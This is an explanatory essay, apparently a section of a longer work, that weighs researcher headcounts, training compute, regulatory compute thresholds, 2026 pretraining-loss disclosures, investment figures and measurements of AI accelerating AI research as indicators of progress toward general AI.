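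In 1938, hardly anyone was trying to release nuclear energy on a large scale. One of the few was the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He applied for a patent the next year, though he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction. He then assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so nobody searching published patents would have seen it.

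Most people who worked on fission joined after its discovery in Berlin. Physicists published about 100 papers on it within a year or so. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold their results for fear of helping Germany, so the number of papers fell just as the subject became more dangerous. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the lack of papers and correctly took it as a sign of secret weapons research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and tested a bomb in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery.

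The history of the bomb partly supports the headcount argument. The discovery alone hurt nobody. Building the bomb took an enormous targeted effort, and the number of people involved rose before the danger arrived, as the more careful version of the argument predicts. But the rise was quick and secret, so someone relying on public counts would have had perhaps a year of clear warning, followed by a misleading decline.

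Counting would have worked much better for the Apollo programme. When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight. But engineers understood the physics and knew broadly what they had to build, and a landing could only come from work aimed at it. That work was public, and at its peak it involved about 400,000 people. A count in 1960 would have shown correctly that no landing was close, and a count in 1965 would have shown that one might be. But the 1960 count would have been a poor guide to whether a landing would happen by 1969, because a political decision abruptly changed how effort was divided.

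### The projects nobody traces

Fission and Apollo are famous because they worked. The weapons in Hindsight and the treatments in Comroe and Dripps' study were also successes, and choosing only successes hides how often each kind of research fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country funds 10,000 undirected research projects and 100 targeted ones, and that 50 of the undirected projects and 30 of the targeted ones contribute to a breakthrough. A study that traces the breakthroughs back to these projects will find that 62.5% of them were undirected. But 30% of the targeted projects contributed, compared with 0.5% of the undirected ones. The study cannot show this difference because it leaves out the 9,950 undirected projects that didn't contribute.

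The difference between 30% and 0.5% should matter to someone deciding which project to fund, but someone worried about surprises should care about the 50, because enough very unlikely sources can together produce most of the surprises. So even if any particular piece of narrow AI research is unlikely to lead to general intelligence, it doesn't follow that narrow research as a whole won't.

Famous successes can also make targeted effort look more reliable than it is. Governments have funded fusion power research since the 1950s, and thousands of people have worked on it, but for decades the research produced no commercial power station. When nobody knows how much research remains, the number of people working on a technology can be a misleading guide to results, whether that number is high or low.

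How researchers divide their effort predicts results well when people know roughly how to reach a goal, the work is too large to finish by accident, and outsiders can see it, as they were for Apollo. It predicts poorly when a crucial discovery is still missing or when methods pass easily between fields. AI has resembled both fission and Apollo in some ways. Its central design came from people working on translation, but the largest models required a great deal of money and computing power, which outsiders can at least partly measure.

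## Training compute as an indicator

Training compute avoids some of the problems with counting researchers. Using it doesn't require deciding who works on AGI, and a FLOP is the same unit in a translation system as in a chatbot. Outsiders can also estimate the total, at least roughly, when a developer won't disclose it.

### How to estimate it

For a language model the usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

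where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another four. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

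6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Some newer models use only part of the network for each token. For these, N is the number of parameters in use at any one time.

Leading developers now rarely publish N or D, so estimators often start from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Each input is a guess, and small errors in several of them can easily make the total wrong by a factor of three or more.

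### How fast it has grown

*AI and Compute* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 notable systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, compared with roughly 20 months before that.

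Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while a doubling time of six months multiplies it by about 1,000. The 2018 trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used an exceptionally large amount of compute and that Sevilla and colleagues treated as an outlier. In 2024 Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, which is fairly close to the six-month doubling time and much slower than the 3.4-month one.

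### How well it predicts test scores

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested whether training compute predicts benchmark scores. He fitted curves to the smaller models from 11 families and used them to predict the scores of models with about ten times the compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on many difficult tasks, and by 18 points for single tasks.

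An error of 6 points is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but an error of 18 points could be the difference between a model that usually fails at a task and one that succeeds half the time.

Two models trained with nearly the same compute can also differ considerably in capability. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla did, though DeepMind changed little between them except the balance between model size and training data.

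### Effective compute

Forecasters try to account for such improvements with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs a third as many operations to reach the same performance, a training run that uses it has three times the effective compute of a run of the same size that uses the old method.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

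For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable when the training data differs. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient.

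A third estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. According to 4o4-ai's summary of a METR note, the record became 31 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
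| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | 6.5 times |

The speedrun figure is probably too high for this purpose. Contestants tune everything to one small model and one target, and some of the gain comes from keeping the processors busier, which saves time but not operations. Patel and Han's figure is probably too low in one respect, because they think the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't show. It may be too high in another, because they suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.

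There may be no single right number for how much a design improves efficiency, because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who tested it only on small models would see little value in it.

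If physical compute grows 4.5 times a year, the three rates in the table imply that effective compute grows by about 600, 2,000 or 25,000 times in three years. Effective compute is the better concept, but it is much harder to observe than physical compute. Outsiders can count chips, but they mostly learn about secret efficiency improvements from the resulting model, which is too late to help predict it.

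### Thresholds in law

Legislators have used physical compute to decide which models need special rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold.

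California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above the same level, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

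Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and so potentially more harmful. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists, which a rule based on test results would not allow. And a threshold exempts the great majority of developers, who could never afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold used only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to determine which precautions a developer must take.

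Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly because small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. She argued that a fixed compute threshold would therefore soon catch the wrong models. She recommended that governments that still wanted a threshold adjust it over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

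The two sides are closer than they look, since a first filter may flag some harmless models without much damage, but must not miss the dangerous ones. Hooker's worry looks better founded now than it did in 2024, partly because of evidence from Anthropic. Two of the company's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had helped make compute a respectable predictor as the first two names on the 2020 scaling-laws paper. On December 4, 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

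Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If both figures are right, several of the most capable models of 2026 took less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

However, McCandlish said "most", and a reader who replied to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. The California threshold may therefore cover the strongest models and miss slightly weaker ones. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, but it is unusual for a company to ask for a rule that would cover more of its own products.

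A lower threshold would stay useful for somewhat longer. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. Some specialised models, including ones for biology, are already below both thresholds.

### Compute that the total misses or misjudges

A model's ability now also depends heavily on how its developer divides the compute. Both laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operation spent on it may add much more or much less ability than one spent on pretraining.

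OpenAI's models show how far training compute and capability can diverge. The table uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 took the figures from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining was almost equally good. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but came third. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

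Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75% of the frontier rate, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. But it suggests that someone who tracked only pretraining would have missed roughly half of recent progress.

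The compute trend also doesn't predict when a developer will master reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A plausible explanation is that each company's progress sped up when it learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that Anthropic learned later.

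Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when answering. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP, and a thousand attempts at a hard problem would use 10^19, a millionth of the EU's threshold. A user with a modest budget can get results that the developer never saw in testing. It is hard to say how much this has contributed to recent progress because, as Epoch AI observes, developers began using more compute for answers at about the same time as they began using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, the exception being a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

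A third gap concerns small models trained on the outputs of large ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how capable these can be by fine-tuning much smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced by its large reasoning model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. It also did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning. Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts towards a model's total. But generating the data takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the large model, so a capable small model can be far below a threshold that the large one crossed.

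### The 2026 loss data

In late 2026 two companies published figures that allow a better test of forecasts based on compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and released OpenAI's own figures. He used log-perplexity, another name for the loss that Kaplan and colleagues plotted in 2020.

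OpenAI measured its models' next-token prediction loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. The typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra.

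Most of the improvement came at the end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as four to ten. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from 0.9 to Astra's level.

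The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of what this would mean in compute. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05 and starts at 0.9, a fall of 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. The exponent comes from much older models and a different kind of text, so neither estimate is very reliable. But the trend in physical compute, which has grown by a factor of four to five a year, gave no reason to expect such a change.

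One possible explanation is that methods improved suddenly, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. Another is that the break is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the graph.

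The third, more mundane explanation comes from the forum user gw, who argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

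Anthropic's figures, published 12 days after OpenAI's, give gw some support. On Anthropic's test data, loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, well short of seven times. The comparison also favors the later period, because it ends with an unreleased model. So something probably did speed up across the industry in 2026, but much of OpenAI's jump looks like catching up.

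Under every explanation except the artefact, a forecast based on compute alone would have been wrong twice. It would have predicted steady gains in OpenAI's pretraining from 2023 to 2025, but Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It would then have missed the sudden fall. OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than FLOP, as Raschka (2026) notes with regret in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that fall came from extra compute.

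Loss has an important advantage over compute as an indicator because it reflects improvements in method as well as the size of the run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it would work as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and a cap on pretraining could push companies to do more of that instead. A company could also make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, such as by changing the last stage of pretraining, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. According to METR's analysis, as 机器之心 reports it, the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss did not bring an equally sudden rise on the Epoch index.

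### Who could build a leading model

Compute is most useful for ruling out people who couldn't train a leading model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 90 days. No hobbyist has that many, and hardly any university does. Companies have to order the chips and arrange space and power for them long before they can use them, so an observer who tracks large clusters can list fairly well who could train a leading model in the next year or two. McCandlish's disclosure shows that the list is longer than most people had thought. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough.

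But a company can have the chips without the methods, as OpenAI's two lean years suggest. The size of a company's largest training run is also becoming a poor indicator of what the company is doing. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even though compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Outsiders would therefore learn more from figures on how a company divides its whole supply of compute, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making such figures public.

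None of this predicts particular abilities. OpenAI reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone with perfect knowledge of every training run in the world might be able to predict when a model will reach 0.70, but not whether it will be better at designing drugs or at breaking into computers.

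## Investment and research labour as indicators

A company has to raise money, find data-centre space and hire people before it can train a model, so spending and research labour might be earlier indicators of progress than training compute. Both have grown very fast. But published investment figures cover much more than AI research, and the number of human researchers is harder to interpret now that AI does some of the research.

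### Four kinds of AI investment

"AI investment" can mean at least four things. Venture funding is money that investors pay for a share of a company. Construction spending covers data centres, including their chips and power supplies. Research budgets pay for experiments, training and researchers' salaries. Serving costs are what a developer spends to run finished models for customers.

Anthropic's filings for its planned public offering include recent figures for most of these. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm. By late October it had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Funding would have been a poor measure of its research, because customers were covering most of its costs. In the first nine months of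 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025.

Funding shows what a company may soon be able to afford. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed in November to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56–63 billion.

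Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total, like Anthropic's $18.8 billion, covers both research and serving customers.

### How much notice construction gives

Large data centres take years to plan and build, and developers sign contracts for the capacity well before they can use it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing listed $417 billion of contracts for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and another $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. In 2026, these contracts therefore show part of the compute that Anthropic expects to have in 2031, long before anyone has designed the models it will train.

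The totals are easy to misread, partly because most of the money is not due for years. A week after that filing, an amended version put all of Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, now including short-term deals and leases that had not yet begun. Only $69.8 billion, or 8%, falls due within a year. About half falls due before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. The total is about six times the cash, short-term investments and credit that Anthropic had available in September, so the company is betting that its revenue will keep growing. Sacra lists delays in capacity and weak demand among the risks. A data centre can't train models while it waits for a connection to the electricity grid, even if its owner has already spent heavily on it.

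Data centre construction is a good early indicator of how much compute the industry will have, but a much weaker indicator of who will have it, because the company that builds a data centre does not necessarily use it. SpaceX built up its capacity rapidly, then began renting some of it to Anthropic and Google. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. An observer who followed construction would have expected those chips but could easily have attributed them to the wrong developer.

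Prices distort the spending figures too. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. The number of computing operations probably grew by a smaller percentage, because the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

Some of the money also returns to the investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and buy access to its models. If Google invests a billion dollars that Anthropic then spends on Google's chips, a careless total could count the billion twice, as funding and as compute. Accounting losses are even less useful as an indicator. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and its operating loss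 was $1.3 billion.

### What research budgets pay for

Research budgets are closer to what a forecaster wants, but developers seldom publish them. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $1.8 billion for serving users, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research computing in 2024 and $5 billion for training and research together. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

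Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The low ends give $130 million and the high ends nearly $1.2 billion, though the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Epoch AI put the total for the final runs of all OpenAI's models at about $500 million.

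In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this with the research spending that two Chinese developers disclosed when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
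| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. A forecast based on the size of single training runs would have missed about nine tenths of OpenAI's research spending on compute. The missed share may be smaller when measured in operations rather than dollars, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

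If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should need to spend much less. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits that idea because a high share of its spending went on final runs. But that share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent far more on experiments and other research than on final runs. Three companies are too few to show how much imitation saves, but a follower's budget may well understate how close it is to the frontier.

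### Researchers and compute

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to make an output. A simple one for AI research is

Y = L^a × K^(1 − a)

where Y is research output, L is the researchers' labour, K is the compute they have for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles the output, and doubling only one multiplies it by 1.41.

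This formula, called Cobb–Douglas, assumes that each input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. A team with few chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team with few people can have the computer try thousands of settings. If the two inputs were perfect substitutes, output would depend only on their sum. At the opposite extreme, adding more of one input is useless without enough of the other, just as a company with nine buses gains nothing from a tenth driver.

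The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where research falls between these extremes. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a company will use about σ% less compute per researcher. σ is infinite for perfect substitutes, 1 for Cobb–Douglas, and 0 for buses and drivers.

Suppose a university and a frontier developer each have 100 researchers, and one unit of compute is enough to run all of one researcher's experiments. The university has 1 unit and the developer has 100. The table shows their research output, with the developer's original output set at 100.

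| | Perfect substitutes | Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.5 | Each input limits the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 100 researchers | 50.5 | 10 | 1 |
| University, 200 researchers | 100.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Developer, 100 researchers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer, 200 researchers | 150 | 141 | 100 |

With the same headcount, the developer produces two, ten or a hundred times as much as the university, depending on σ. Many academics have moved from universities to developers. If all 100 of the university's researchers did so, the two groups' combined output would rise from 110 to 141 in the Cobb–Douglas case. A headcount would not show this increase, because the same 200 people would still be working on the same subject.

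It is uncertain whether compute limits AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, with two models and got opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was close to 0, meaning that compute and labour could barely substitute for each other.

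If a company's research compute and its largest models both grow tenfold, its researchers can run ten times as many small experiments as before, but no more full-sized ones. This helps them a lot if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. If ideas have to be tried at full size, the extra compute doesn't help, and neither will hiring more researchers. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, especially on research compute and wages, and neither model is clearly better. Some new designs help large models much more than small ones, which favours the second model, at least for some kinds of research.

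### AI as research labour

Until recently the labour in these formulas came from people, so a company could increase it only by hiring, training or having staff work longer hours. Now it can also run more copies of a model. Research effort can therefore grow while headcount stays the same, and money spent on chips buys labour as well as experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI systems as separate inputs, and a shortage of either could hold research back, as could a shortage of human labour.

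How far AI can replace researchers depends heavily on the tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a company could achieve with unlimited compute:

maximum output = L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

In this formula, L is the human labour available, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The elasticity must be below 1, meaning that doing more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. The table applies the formula to a team whose output without AI is 1.

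| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum output if σ = 0 | Maximum output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If σ is 0 and AI can do half the tasks, the company can at most double its output, by moving all its people to the other half. More chips won't raise that limit. But going from 90% of tasks to 99% raises it at least tenfold. Someone watching for rapid progress should therefore track which tasks still need a person, which a count of researchers doesn't show.

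### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already contributes to AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

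Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", used this to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That is close to the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

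The group now expects AI to reach the "Superhuman AI Researcher" level in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The group wrote the update in a hurry and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The 1.7 figure can't be more reliable than METR's factor of two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3. METR's 80% is also tentative, and the reasons for it are secret because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that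 METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

For progress to double in speed, researchers would have to speed up by much more. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If those matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise ninefold (three squared). Allowing for other mixes, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

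Estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress differ. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would take a speed-up of about fortyfold, ten times the roughly fourfold speed-up it was then observing. The AI safety group Redwood Research replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about fivefold would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model implied about eightfold. The last two columns of the table below assume that progress depends on the speed-up raised to a fixed power.

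| Source | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Progress if researchers work 4 times as fast | Progress if researchers work 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Cotra | 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Anthropic's staff informally report that they now work about 12 times as fast. In Cotra's row, this fits METR's doubling rather well. If Anthropic's old estimate and the staff's figure are both right, faster researchers would account for only a 1.6-fold speedup in progress, so either METR's figure is too high or something else caused part of the acceleration. If the staff are exaggerating, faster researchers explain even less of it.

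A company also could not easily get this speed-up by hiring. If it doubled its staff every year, it would need more than three years to grow tenfold, and ten times as many people would not do ten times as much useful work. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside.

### Code and results

The staff's own estimates are weak evidence. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Newer tools are far better, but people may still judge their effect just as poorly. In May 2026 METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

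Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone differ widely. In August the AI Futures Project compared a METR study, which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, with an April survey of Anthropic staff, which found an average of 4 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on an estimate of 2 times.

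Developers also publish the share of their code written by AI, which sounds more objective but can't show how much faster the work goes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, total output could be ten times what it was, if people still write as much as before, or it may not have changed, if AI has only taken over what people used to type.

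In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to convert code output into research speed. He treated coding and the rest of a researcher's work as two inputs to a Cobb–Douglas function, weighted by the share of time each used to take. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time, AI now multiplies the amount of code by eight, and other work goes no faster. Research then goes √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. If coding took only a fifth of the time, research goes about 1.5 times as fast.

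This could easily be too generous, since other work may limit research more than the formula assumes. Suppose a program used to take ten hours to write and two to check. AI now writes it in minutes, but checking takes four hours because nobody on the team knows the code. The job now takes about four hours instead of twelve, a threefold speed-up, and an even faster AI programmer would hardly improve on that. Deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish limit research in a similar way.

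A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if coding used to take half of researchers' time and other work were a complete bottleneck, researchers could at most double their useful output, even if coding took no time. They would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code as before. So if a company's code output has grown much more than that, either people have found ways around the bottleneck or much of the extra code is of little use. For example, a team might test many more ideas without finding many more good ones. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

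METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it measures how quickly the models improved, regardless of how much code anyone wrote. But it relies largely on tasks with clear answers, so it reflects general progress only as well as those tasks do.

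## Benchmarks and task length as indicators

Like training compute, benchmark scores can be tracked without deciding who works on AGI, but unlike compute, they measure ability directly. A score reflects the combined effect of compute, better methods and reinforcement learning, so it can show progress from a source that forecasters weren't tracking.

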